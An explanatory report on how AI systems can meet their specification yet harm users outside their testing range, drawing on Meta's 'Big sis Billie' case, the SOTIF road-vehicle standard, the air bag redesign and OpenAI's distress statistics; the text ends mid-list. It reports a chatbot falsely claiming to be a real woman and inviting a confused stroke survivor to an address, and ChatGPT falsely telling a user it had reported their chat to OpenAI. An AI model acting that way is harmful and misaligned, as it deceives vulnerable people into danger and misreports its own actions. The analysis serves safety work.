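# When an AI system works to specification but harms users it was never tested on

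## How a system can meet its specification and still hurt someone

An AI system works to specification when it behaves as its developer intended. That does not make it safe for everyone, because developers write specifications and run tests with certain users in mind. The system can harm other people without malfunctioning, including people with disabilities or cognitive impairment and people in a mental health crisis. Preventing that harm means finding those people, testing with them, noticing when one of them is using the system, and protecting them. Much of the vocabulary for this work comes from a safety standard for road vehicles and only partly fits chatbots.

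### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired cook from Piscataway, New Jersey, died on 28 March 2025 after a fall. He had been on his way to New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created and offered on Facebook Messenger. He believed Billie was a young woman. Horwitz (2025) reported the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the family's account and the chat transcript.

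Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. He recovered physically, but his family said he never regained the focus to work in a professional kitchen or even to cook at home. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Facebook was his main social outlet apart from his wife and children.

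The whole transcript is about a thousand words long and begins with Wongbandue typing the letter "T", apparently by accident. He first addressed Billie as a sister. In often garbled messages, he wrote that he had had a stroke, was confused, and liked her. He never asked for romantic role play, but the replies turned romantic, and when he suggested that they meet before going further, the chatbot proposed a visit. He asked repeatedly whether she was real. The chatbot replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and then gave him a New York street address with a door code. A notice at the top of the chat warned that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the persona's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared beside her picture.

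On 25 March his family tried to talk him out of the trip, hid his phone and then called the police. The officers told his wife that they could persuade him to carry a tracking tag but could not stop him from going. He set off for the station at 8:45 in the evening, jogging with a roller bag. About half an hour later the tag stopped moving near a Rutgers University car park, where he had fallen. He was not breathing when the ambulance arrived. The death certificate gives the cause as "blunt force injuries of the neck".

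OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in the intergovernmental economic organisation's AI incident monitor, states that the chatbot's conduct "directly" led to the injury and death. Reuters's evidence supports a weaker claim. The transcript establishes that the chatbot claimed to be a real person and invited him to visit, and the family's account makes it very likely that he left home because of it. But Horwitz describes no witness to the fall, and the dark, his hurry, the bag and his health may each have contributed. His daughter believes that he would probably have stayed home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real, which is plausible but can't be tested. The weaker claim is enough for prevention, because a confused man setting out at night for an invented address is in danger whether or not he falls.

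### What Meta's standards allowed

Meta's staff and contractors built and trained its chatbots using an internal rulebook of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which Meta confirmed was authentic. The rulebook defined what output they should treat as acceptable, with the caveat that acceptable did not mean ideal or even preferable. Horwitz reported in a companion story that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rulebook.

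| Chatbot conduct | Under the standards Reuters reviewed | After Reuters asked, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic or sensual talk with a child | Expressly acceptable | Meta removed the passages |
| Romantic role play with an adult | Permitted | Unchanged |
| Giving false information | Permitted | Unchanged |
| Telling a user that the bot is a real person | No restriction | Meta would not discuss it |
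| Proposing a meeting in person | No restriction | No change reported |

The lower two rows matter most for Wongbandue, and they record gaps in the guidelines rather than explicit permissions. Reuters summarized the guidelines as allowing bots to claim they are real; more precisely, Horwitz found nothing in them that forbade it. Either way, someone checking a transcript against the rules would have nothing to flag. A gap is harder to fix, though, because somebody has to notice that a rule is missing, whereas anyone can delete a bad rule once it becomes embarrassing.

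Current and former employees told Reuters that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. These accounts describe the company's priorities, but they don't establish that anyone considered a rule against claiming to be human and rejected it, so the omission may have been an oversight.

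A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages on children erroneous and at odds with company policy, and conceded that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta declined to comment on the death. Its later announcements concern teenagers. The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) covers the interim changes of late August. Meta's October statement, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025), set out plans for parental controls, and a January 2026 update to it announced a worldwide pause on teenagers' access to AI characters. Reuters won a Pulitzer Prize for the reporting, and *Reuters wins beat reporting Pulitzer for Meta investigations* (Ax, 2026) credits it with a change to the chatbot rules that also concerned minors, the end of romantic talk with children.

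None of these measures would have covered a 76-year-old. Within days of the story, Robert Mahari of Stanford University said in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that vulnerability is not limited to children and may extend to anyone who is lonely, and that policymakers may rely too heavily on age checks. The related problem of chatbots posing as people also persists. Cole reported in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (November 2026) that when a tester tried a boundary-pushing fan scenario to see whether Muse, a Meta chatbot, would stop, Muse encouraged it.

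### The basic terms

A **specification** is the written or implied statement of what a system should do, used to check whether it does it. Billie had at least two. The written one was the content standards, which allowed flirting with an adult. The implied one was her role as an older sister. Meta launched the original Billie in 2023 as "your ride-or-die older sister", and the later version still introduced herself as an older sister and confidante. Flirting with a user arguably violated that specification. So the claim that a system "met its specification" is incomplete unless the person making it says which specification they mean.

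**Verification** asks whether the system meets its specification. Suppose a reviewer had gone through Wongbandue's transcript with the content standards in hand. Romance with an adult, allowed. A false statement, allowed. A claim to be human and an invitation to an apartment, no rule. The transcript passes. **Validation** asks whether the system serves real users safely, and there the same transcript fails badly. (This is a reconstruction. Horwitz does not report what checks Meta ran on Billie.)

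The **design envelope** is the range of users, states and conditions for which a developer designed and tested the system. Billie's design envelope is not public, but its safeguards hint at it. A notice at the top of a chat protects a user who reads it, remembers it after it has scrolled away, and believes it over a direct, affectionate assurance to the contrary. Wongbandue was a **user outside the envelope**, a person whose abilities, state or circumstances, whether permanent or temporary, fell outside what the developer had designed and tested for.

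The **evaluation population** is the set of real or simulated people on whom a developer tests a system's safety. If everyone in it can use the notice, no number of test conversations will reveal anyone the notice fails to protect.

### Danger without malfunction

Carmakers treat broken parts and badly conceived functions as separate safety problems. The international standard ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. A companion standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF, covers danger from systems that have no fault. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from "**functional insufficiencies**", which are gaps in the specification or performance limits that cause danger although nothing has broken.

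*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hands-off driving, which lets drivers release the wheel on, say, divided highways with clear lane markings. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the feature can switch on where the driver still needs to steer. The fault-based analysis put this event in the lowest category, which requires no special safety measures, because the driver formally remains responsible for the car. The SOTIF analysis found that the same event could cause severe injury. Meta's notice about AI-generated messages similarly leaves the user formally responsible for deciding what to believe.

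An insufficient specification is incomplete or wrong. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a driving function whose incomplete rule for following distance lets the car get too close to the vehicle ahead. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a radar with too short a range. Either can have no effect until a "triggering condition" activates it. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the condition for an object detector might be an oddly shaped object in bad weather.

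How to classify Billie's case depends on whether any rule required something safer. If Meta had required its chatbots to disclose that they were software, and this one had failed to comply, the insufficiency would have been one of performance, and better training might have fixed it. Horwitz found no such rule, so the specification was insufficient, and more training towards the same rules would have left the danger in place. The triggering condition was the combination of a romantic persona, a sincere question about whether Billie was real, and a man whose impairment left him poorly placed to doubt the answer.

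ISO 21448 helps least with this kind of gap. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), the standard offers general guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying specification insufficiencies. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the standard's definitions are also circular, since functional insufficiencies cause hazardous behaviour and are defined as whatever contributes to it. The circularity matters less for cars than for chatbots, because everybody recognises a collision. The same flirtatious message from a chatbot can entertain one adult and be a hazard to another, so nobody can identify the hazardous behaviour without first describing the user.

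The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas. The table adds chatbot examples invented for this report.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: an adult who knows that Billie is software flirts for fun | Area 2: a child receives romantic messages |
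| **Unknown** | Area 4: someone uses Billie to practise English, which no one had planned for | Area 3: a user packs a bag to visit her, which no one had considered |

Developers try to shrink Areas 2 and 3 by using analysis and testing to find unknown hazards, then changing the system or restricting it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the work on unknown hazards as continuing until no unreasonable risk remains.

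The evidence is partly against placing Wongbandue's death under Area 3, as something nobody could have foreseen. A company that puts the letters "AI" under a persona's name presumably expects that some users would otherwise take it for a person. By the time of Horwitz's report, New York and Maine had also passed laws requiring chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Meta may not have foreseen the combination of that mistake with cognitive impairment and a journey at night, but that uncertainty ended in August 2025 at the latest. Horwitz reported that in test chats four months after the death, Billie was still proposing dates, including one at a real rooftop bar in Manhattan.

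### Misuse, abuse and other exclusions

ISO 21448 also covers **reasonably foreseeable misuse**, meaning use the maker did not intend but could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. Misuse can trigger a hazard directly. It can also leave the driver unable to control a hazard that arises some other way, as when someone watches a film while the car steers. The standard calls this indirect misuse.

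The standard excludes deliberate abuse. The final-draft wording on GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, gives the example of a driver who attaches a substitute hand to the wheel to fool the sensor that checks for hands. ISO also excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cyberattacks, and direct physical effects of the equipment, such as eye damage from a laser sensor. The standard is also not meant for older systems with well-trusted tests. ISO's examples of these include air bags, which killed children even though they had passed their tests.

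Wongbandue's conduct was neither misuse nor abuse. He used a chat persona to chat, asked the right question and believed the answer. A harder case is someone in a suicidal crisis who rewords a refused request as fiction to get an answer. This is deliberate and plainly goes against the intended use, so under a literal reading of the exclusion, the safety analysis would leave it out. The exclusion makes sense for drivers because we can expect them to know better and to stop, but a crisis undermines that expectation. A chatbot developer who adopts the standard should not adopt this exclusion automatically.

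### Where the road-vehicle terms stop fitting

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes SOTIF as particularly relevant to general-purpose AI, but notes that extending such methods to it needs further work. Much of that work concerns limits on when a system may be used. A driving feature has an "operational design domain", the stated conditions in which it may run, and engineers can build it to stay off outside them. The only comparable limit Horwitz reports for Meta's chatbots is a minimum age of 13, and a user could otherwise open a chat with Billie at any hour, in any state of mind, about anything.

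*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes giving general AI systems their own operational domains and assessing risk separately for each intended use. According to the paper, most algorithmic audits examine a system's general properties without regard to where it will operate. The proposal suits a tool for summarising medical notes but helps less with a companion persona, whose intended use is open-ended conversation.

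The other difficulty is writing the specification. Engineers can state how hard a car should brake in a given scenario and then measure it. Meta's long rulebook worked largely through examples of acceptable and unacceptable output, and no list of examples covers everything a person might type. Acceptable risk is also harder to define. Carmakers can argue that an automated function is at least as safe as a competent human driver, but it is unclear whose record a digital companion should match.

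Even the standard risk ratings depend on who the user is. ISO 26262 grades a hazard by severity, by probability of exposure, and by how easily the people involved can control it. The grades run from QM, where ordinary quality management is enough, through A to D. Nobody designed the scale for chatbots, but it makes a useful illustration. Take a false invitation to a meeting, with life-threatening severity (S3) and low exposure (E2). In the grading table that Abbaspour and colleagues reproduce, the result depends on controllability:

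- A user who can easily see through the invitation makes it "simply controllable" (C1), and the grade is QM.
- A user who cannot makes it "difficult to control or uncontrollable" (C3), and the grade is B.

The message is identical in both cases. An assessor who considers only the first user will conclude that it needs no special safety work. ISO 21448 is stricter. As Abbaspour and colleagues read it, any hazard with severity and controllability classes above zero needs further analysis, but this helps only if the assessor has thought of the second user.

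### Trait, state and circumstance

A person can be outside the range a system was tested for because of a lasting trait, a temporary state or a circumstance. Wongbandue's case involved all three, and each would have called for a different precaution.

The lasting trait in Wongbandue's case was the loss of mental focus after his stroke. Traits are the easiest to plan for, since a developer can recruit stroke survivors for testing, but they are not always recorded. Wongbandue was still waiting for his dementia screening, so a question at sign-up about diagnosed conditions might well not have identified him.

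His bouts of confusion were temporary. Temporary states also affect people with no lasting impairment, such as someone who is drunk, feverish, newly bereaved or in a panic. A developer cannot list these people because who belongs on the list changes by the hour.

His isolation was a circumstance of his life. He had been forced to retire, his social world had shrunk, and he spent late nights messaging friends in distant time zones. No test of memory or reasoning would have detected this. Circumstances can also protect people. His wife, daughter and son all recognised that something was wrong and tried to stop him, including by hiding his phone, though none of them knew until afterwards that the friend was a chatbot. Someone living alone would have had nobody at home to intervene.

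Whether someone is inside the envelope depends on the person, the moment and what they are using the system for. If Wongbandue had asked a chatbot that same week how long to boil an egg, his stroke would hardly have mattered, and he would have been well inside the envelope.

The transcript shows how quickly that can change. An accidental letter and a greeting to a "sister" carried little danger. Wongbandue then disclosed his stroke and his confusion, a direct sign that he might be outside the envelope. When the chatbot declared its love, he replied that they should wait and meet first, which was sound judgment. His repeated questions about whether she was real showed even better judgment. An honest answer at that point might have brought him back inside the envelope, but the answer he got took him further out. The danger could have grown even if his impairment stayed the same from the first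 message to the last, because the chatbot's replies were among the conditions he had to cope with.

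## A worked precedent: air bags that passed their tests and killed children

Air bags are an unusually well-documented case of a safety device that met its specification and killed people whom the tests had left out. The main account is *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), a rule in which the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) explained how the deaths had happened and what carmakers had to change. Later crash data show which changes worked.

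### What the crash tests measured

A frontal air bag has less than 50 milliseconds to fill. *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags* (Kahane, 2006) explains that filling a bag this fast takes high-pressure gas, and that the force is greatest as the bag bursts out of its cover. This makes the bag dangerous at close range. Someone sitting normally meets the bag after it has filled, but someone within two or three inches of the cover is hit as it bursts out.

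To certify a car, manufacturers crashed it into a rigid barrier at up to 30 mph, with belted dummies in one test and unbelted dummies in another. NHTSA acknowledged in its 1998 proposed rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, that these tests specified only dummies of an average-sized man. Fewer than 15% of Americans wore seat belts in the early 1980s, so designers concentrated on stopping an unbelted man, which required a powerful air bag. No required test used a child dummy or placed any dummy against the dashboard.

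The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, concluded in 1996 that passenger air bags met NHTSA's requirements but were "not acceptable as a protective device for children positioned in front of them", which means they had passed verification but failed validation.

NHTSA had discussed the risk to people sitting too close to the air bag in 1977, and in 1981 one of its contractors reported building inflators that could spare children in that position. A 1984 rule allowed manufacturers to use such technology but did not require it, and most of it did not reach new cars until the late 1990s. Forecasters had misjudged the size of the risk. According to Kahane, analyses from the 1970s and 1980s predicted far more benefit than harm for almost every group except infants. In ISO 21448's terms, this was a known hazard that nobody had measured properly.

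### How a good average hid the harm

By spring 2000 NHTSA estimated that air bags had saved 5,303 people. Its investigators had also examined individual cases and confirmed that air bags had caused 158 deaths: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. Another 38 cases were still under investigation.

That is about 34 people saved for each person killed, but drivers made up 85% of those saved. On the passenger side the figures were 807 saved and 98 killed, or about 8 to 1. *Fatality Reduction by Air Bags* (Kahane, 1996) credited passenger bags with saving 88 people aged 13 or older by the end of 1995, by which time they had apparently killed 14 children.

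A count of deaths still does not give the net effect on children, because air bags may also have saved some. Kahane's 2006 study estimated that effect by using cars with an air bag only for the driver as a control group. Many models were built this way for several years. The study examined frontal crashes that killed the driver, a child in the front seat, or both, and used the driver deaths to adjust for crash severity.

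| Front passenger seat | Child deaths | Driver deaths | Child deaths per driver death |
|---|---|---|---|
| No air bag | 270 | 297 | 0.909 |
| Original air bag | 348 | 261 | 1.333 |

Dividing 1.333 by 0.909 gives 1.47, so the air bag raised a child's risk of dying in a frontal crash by 47% (95% confidence interval 17% to 85%). If the ratio of child to driver deaths had stayed at 0.909, there would have been about 237 child deaths for the 261 driver deaths in the table's second row, roughly 110 fewer than occurred. The University of Washington's *Air bags offer little protection to unrestrained passengers* (2002) also reports a net increase in risk for children aged 12 and under, and a 21% reduction for belted passengers.

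Those 110 children's deaths would barely change an overall death rate. Kahane's counts for 1990 to 2003 add up to 33,611 frontal deaths in seats with the original air bags, and only 351 of the dead were children. An extra 110 deaths raises the total by about a third of one per cent, while air bags were cutting drivers' overall risk of death by about 11%. The problem is obvious when the same records are split by age. Investigators attributed 42% of the child deaths to the air bag, compared with 0.3% of the driver deaths.

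Even "children" turned out to be too broad a category:

| Age of child | Change in risk of death in a frontal crash with an original air bag |
|---|---|
| Under 1 | +208% |
| 1–5 | +129% |
| 6–10 | +37% (not statistically significant) |
| 11–12 | −51% |

### What the dead had in common

When NHTSA looked for the cause, it found that everyone who died had been very close to the air bag when it began to inflate. That was the one fact common to them all, "not their height, weight, gender, or age".

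They came too close to the air bag in different ways. Eighteen infants were in rear-facing seats directly in front of the bag, which kept their heads near it for the whole journey. Almost all of the 74 older children were unrestrained, and most slid forward when the driver braked before the crash. NHTSA could establish that only 18 of the 60 drivers had worn their belts properly. Kahane adds that anyone can briefly come too close by leaning forward to adjust the radio.

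Group labels such as "child" or "small woman" were a rough guide to who would be too close to the air bag. NHTSA noted in 1998 that the drivers who sat dangerously close were most likely to be small women. But a remedy for children alone would have ignored 66 of the 158 people killed, and it would have included belted children who faced little added risk. Among children aged 6 to 10, the original air bags raised the risk by 94% for those who were unbelted but by a negligible 4% for those who wore belts and were therefore much less likely to end up against the dashboard.

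Closeness to the air bag, unlike a passenger's age, is also something people can address. A manufacturer can set the bag further back or reduce its initial force, and a driver can move the seat.

This explanation has limits, because air bags raised the risk by 92% even for restrained children aged 1 to 5. Restraints that were used incorrectly may still have let them slide. When nobody can observe the dangerous state directly, a label may be the best available warning.

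In Wongbandue's case, the equivalent of closeness to the air bag was probably his belief that Billie was a woman he could visit. His stroke may have made that belief more likely, but many stroke survivors would not share it, and a lonely person with no impairment might.

### Switching the bag off or softening it

The 2000 rule added four crash-test dummies to the one representing an average man: a one-year-old, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman weighing about 110 pounds. It also gave manufacturers two main ways to protect children in the front passenger seat.

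**Suppression** turns the air bag off when a sensor, usually one that measures weight, detects a small child. The tests place child dummies in correctly and incorrectly fitted child seats, and also unrestrained on the passenger seat, sitting, kneeling, standing or lying down.

**Low-risk deployment** opens the bag gently enough that it is unlikely to cause serious injury. Testers put a child dummy against the dashboard, or the small-woman dummy against the steering wheel, and fire the bag.

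Suppression works only if the sensor is right about who is in the seat. Some changes that make a bag gentler, such as a different fold or a lighter fabric, are what NHTSA calls "not information-dependent". They protect anyone close to the bag, including people nobody thought to detect. Safe defaults in AI systems are appealing for the same reason.

NHTSA estimated that if every vehicle had the original air bags, they would kill 187 people a year in low-speed crashes.

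| Approach | Deaths it could prevent each year | Share of the 187 |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Up to 93 | 50% |
| Low-risk air bags | Up to 154 | 82% |
| Multi-stage inflators with weight sensors | Up to 179 | 96% |

Suppression does worse partly because 64 of the 187 were drivers or adult passengers, and a sensor that detects small children cannot help them. All three estimates are also optimistic, since they assume that the equipment always works.

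The sensors were also hard to test. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2001) reports Toyota's complaint that many suppression systems had trouble recognising the test dummies. NHTSA had already proposed letting manufacturers use real children and adults, in parked cars with the air bags switched off. A sensor that recognises every dummy may also still misread a child. NHTSA had no suitable dummy for children aged 7 to 12, so the enlarged test population still had a gap.

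NHTSA later reported that most manufacturers nevertheless chose suppression for children. The agency had expected that keeping the bag off would not reduce young children's protection. Cost may have mattered too, since NHTSA estimated that avoiding unnecessary deployments could save up to $85 in repairs over an average vehicle's life.

### The manufacturers' objection

NHTSA's *High Speed Unbelted Test Requirement of FMVSS No. 208* (2000) describes carmakers' argument that protecting small and average adults called for conflicting air bag designs. General Motors explained that a shallower bag puts less load on a small woman's neck, while a deeper one reduces the forces on an unbelted average man's chest and thighs. The industry's trade association added that half the vehicles had failed in the few 30 mph tests that used an unbelted dummy the size of a small woman.

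NHTSA's tests gave this objection some support. Only three of seven production vehicles kept the small-woman dummy within every injury limit in both front seats. But all three also passed with the average-man dummy. Two of them, a Saturn SL1 and a Ford Econoline van, passed the low-risk test for drivers as well, even though their manufacturers did not have to meet any such combination of tests. The conflict was therefore real in many existing designs, but engineers could resolve it.

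Consumer groups wanted the unbelted crash test to run at up to 30 mph, but NHTSA set the limit at 25 mph for the time being. NHTSA estimated that in the worst case, where manufacturers did only the minimum, air bags built for the faster test would save 229 or 394 more lives, depending on the method of calculation, but would cause 1,345 more serious injuries. It thought the worst case unlikely and chose the option with the least uncertainty for "the occupants who have been most at risk". NHTSA was judging whose risk should count first, and critics could challenge that judgment because the agency had published the possible harm to everyone else.

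### What happened after the redesign

Manufacturers had already begun to soften their air bags. In March 1997 NHTSA temporarily let them replace the unbelted crash test with an easier one, in which a sled jolts the vehicle without crashing it. Peak pressure in the redesigned air bags fell by an average of 13%. Most of the redesigned vehicles that NHTSA tested could still pass the old 30 mph test with a dummy the size of an average man, which suggests that manufacturers could have softened many air bags earlier and stayed within the rules.

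NHTSA compared models over their first 27 months on the road. Air bags caused 1.43 deaths per million registered vehicles in the 1996–97 models and 0.48 in the 1998 models, a fall of 66%. Some of that fall came from changed behaviour. In cars with passenger air bags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999.

Kahane's later figures for children help to separate the two effects:

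| Air bags | Years of crashes | Child deaths caused by air bags, per billion vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1990–97 | 886.7 |
| Original | 1998–2003 | 353.0 |
| Redesigned | 1998–2003 | 61.6 |

The air bags were the same in the first two rows, so the 60% fall in the rate probably reflects mostly changes in what families did. The last two rows cover the same years, so the further 83% fall probably reflects mostly the difference in air bag design. Overall, the rate fell by 93%.

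The redesign also reduced children's overall risk of death in frontal crashes by 45% and did not significantly change the risk for drivers or adult passengers. NHTSA had feared that weaker air bags might raise deaths among unbelted adults by up to 16%. Kahane found 5% more deaths among unbelted drivers and 7% fewer among unbelted passengers aged 13 or older, but neither difference was statistically significant.

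NHTSA's annual count of confirmed deaths peaked at 53 in 1997. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* (2010) lists two for 2007 and one for 2008. The agency then stopped publishing routine counts.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Investigators could count air bag deaths by looking for crashes slow enough to survive in which the injuries matched contact with the bag. No test that clear applies to Wongbandue's fall on the way to a meeting, and a chatbot that deepens someone's delusion may leave no injury to count. Kahane could also compare cars with and without passenger air bags, and calculate a rate from millions of registered vehicles. Someone studying a chatbot may have neither a comparison group nor a reliable count of its vulnerable users.

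Air bags also caused injury through a fixed mechanism, so an engineer could place a dummy against the dashboard, fire the bag and measure the force on its neck. A chatbot's replies depend on the conversation so far, and there is no unit like inches for measuring how close a user is to believing a persona. Softening every reply might also have greater drawbacks for other users than weaker air bags had for adults.

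NHTSA also looked for air bag deaths by reviewing every child passenger death in a national census of fatal crashes, and it sent investigators whenever a crash appeared to have happened at low speed. The detailed public account of Wongbandue's death comes from his family and a journalist, and no AI regulator has a comparable census.

A company that hosts its own chatbot can change it for every user at once, an advantage carmakers did not have with air bags. Air bags kept killing people after the redesign, mainly in the many pre-1998 vehicles still on the road.

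## Finding the users whom testing left out

NHTSA's crash-test rules specified an average-sized man, so anyone who read them could see who was missing. AI developers seldom write down the user they have in mind, so the search for missing users starts with writing that description. For each assumption in it, the developer asks who doesn't fit and estimates how many such people already use the product. The developer then ranks these groups by their size and by how severe and reversible the harm to them would be.

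The best time to look for users whom testing would leave out is before anyone builds the product. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) studied 774 AI applications, including 261 cases of harm, and argue that some ideas are unsafe before anyone writes code. They focused on systems that harmed people who used them as intended, and excluded deliberate misuse.

One of their examples shows how easily an assumption can go unnoticed. They write that moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail transcripts, because users can generally understand the text despite some errors, but not for court records. Hearing users can also play the message back, but a deaf user has only the transcript, which may need to be nearly as accurate as the court's if the message is from a doctor.

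### Writing down the assumed user

A quick way to find the assumptions is to ask what the user must do for each safeguard to work. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company had expanded access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. These safeguards depend on users being willing to call a hotline or able to stop when reminded.

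ChatGPT's alerts to parents depend on a linked account. Common Sense Media points out that outsiders do not know how well OpenAI detects teenagers who log out or give a false age. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that the alerts had not worked.

For a general chatbot, the first three steps might produce this table:

| The design assumes that the user | Negation | Who might fit it |
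|---|---|---|
| Reads fluently | Cannot read or follow a warning | People with an intellectual disability or with aphasia after a stroke; someone reading in a second language |
| Remembers yesterday | Has forgotten the warning | People with dementia or a brain injury; someone who was drunk |
| Knows the speaker is a machine | Believes that a person is replying | Young children; Wongbandue |
| Can stop | Carries on despite harm | Someone in a manic episode; someone with nobody at home to interrupt |
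| Will seek help | Tells nobody else | Someone hiding suicidal thoughts; someone whose partner reads their phone |

For every row, the team should look for a lasting trait, a temporary state and a circumstance, because people tend to think only of diagnoses.

A list of diagnoses would have missed Allan Brooks. Fortune (2025) reported that he had no history of mental illness but spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral with ChatGPT, and got out of it with the help of another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He knew that he was talking to a machine and trusted what it told him, so the table needs another row for users who treat a chatbot's agreement as evidence. Brooks also sought help through ChatGPT, which could not pass his request on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read all of Brooks's chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had reported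 their conversation to OpenAI.

Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, had a therapist, attentive parents and a best friend, but she told none of them about her suicidal thoughts before her death (NPR, *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, 2026). A team that rewrote "will seek help" as "has access to help" would have counted her as safe.

Assumptions also fail in combination. Five assumptions make ten pairs, few enough to check by hand. If Wongbandue's family had known that Billie was a chatbot, they could have told him, which might have made up for the warning he missed.

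Each entry should end in a sentence that someone can test. Microsoft's *Foundations of assessing harm* offers templates for this, including one for intended use that links a feature, a use, a person and a harm. A completed version might read: "If someone uses a companion persona for conversation, a man with confusion after a stroke could set out at night to meet it." The guide's list of marginalized populations includes children, older adults, LGBTQ+ people and ethnic minorities, but does not name disabled people, who fall under "other populations". A team that copied the list could therefore finish the exercise without writing a sentence about disabled people.

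### How people drop out of the tests

Few developers decide to leave disabled people out. They lose them through a series of steps that each look like good practice.

A company whose terms of use ban children under 13 has a reason not to test with them, but some will use the product anyway. The ban may also make them harder to find, because they have to lie about their age. The team should therefore base its list on who actually uses the product, even if the terms prohibit some of those users.

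Recruiting testers through online panels also leaves people out, because the panels supply people who can manage an account, read long instructions and work quickly for small payments. Someone with a moderate intellectual disability is unlikely to sign up, and someone in acute psychosis is even less likely to. Test software that needs a mouse or sets a time limit shuts out people who use a screen reader or a switch.

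Researchers often exclude people with psychosis or suicidal thoughts from testing to protect them, which is a sound reason when an experiment is risky. But if the company then releases the product to everyone, those people will first use it without a researcher monitoring them.

Even when such users take part in a study, data cleaning can remove them. Many online studies include attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, and discard the responses of people who miss them. A study of on-screen warnings needs participants who forget an instruction after two minutes, but these checks can exclude them. Analysts may also delete unusually slow responses as errors.

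Suppose 20 people in a pool of 1,000 have a cognitive impairment, and recruitment, inaccessible software, exclusion criteria and data cleaning each remove half of those remaining. That leaves 20 × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1.25, or about one person. Someone looking at any single step would see only a modest loss.

Even when testing includes someone from a small group, an average score can hide the system's failures for that group. If a system fails everyone in a group that makes up 1% of users and nobody else, it scores 99%. OCAD University's *Trust Meter Technical Specification* (2026), Canadian guidance on people whom AI systems handle badly because their data is unusual, warns about such scores. It adds that training favours common cases, so a system may serve unusual people poorly even when the training data includes them. People with cognitive limitations may also be less able to notice that an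 answer is wrong.

Raters can also share a blind spot. Clinicians mostly know what their patients disclose, and Rottenberg did not tell her therapist. OpenAI drew on clinicians who had practised in 60 countries but came from a narrow range of professions. They agreed with one another on 71–77% of judgments about whether a response was desirable. That figure measures how consistently they applied a standard, and even a panel in perfect agreement could miss the same problem.

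A developer can also overlook people who are already in its records. Before OpenAI began counting users in distress, its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it did not see how common these signs were.

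### What OpenAI counted

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of the shares of ChatGPT users who showed such signs in a given week. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). The Australian Psychological Society converted the first two shares into the head counts below.

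| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million (October 2025) | Of 1.2 billion (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column applies the old shares to the newer user total in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. It is only a projection, because the mix of users and the models have changed. The total may also be too high. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its research that people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

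OpenAI made the estimates without diagnosing anyone, by writing detailed guides to each kind of sensitive conversation and looking for matches in real traffic. The signs also appear in few of a user's messages in a given week. Messages suggesting psychosis or mania made up about 0.01% of all messages, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one.

At such low rates, small detection errors matter a great deal. OpenAI acknowledges that finding a useful share of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. Two invented detectors show how far this could move the 0.07%:

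- If the true share is 0.02%, and a detector catches 80% of real cases but wrongly flags 5 in every 10,000 other users, it flags about 0.07% of users.
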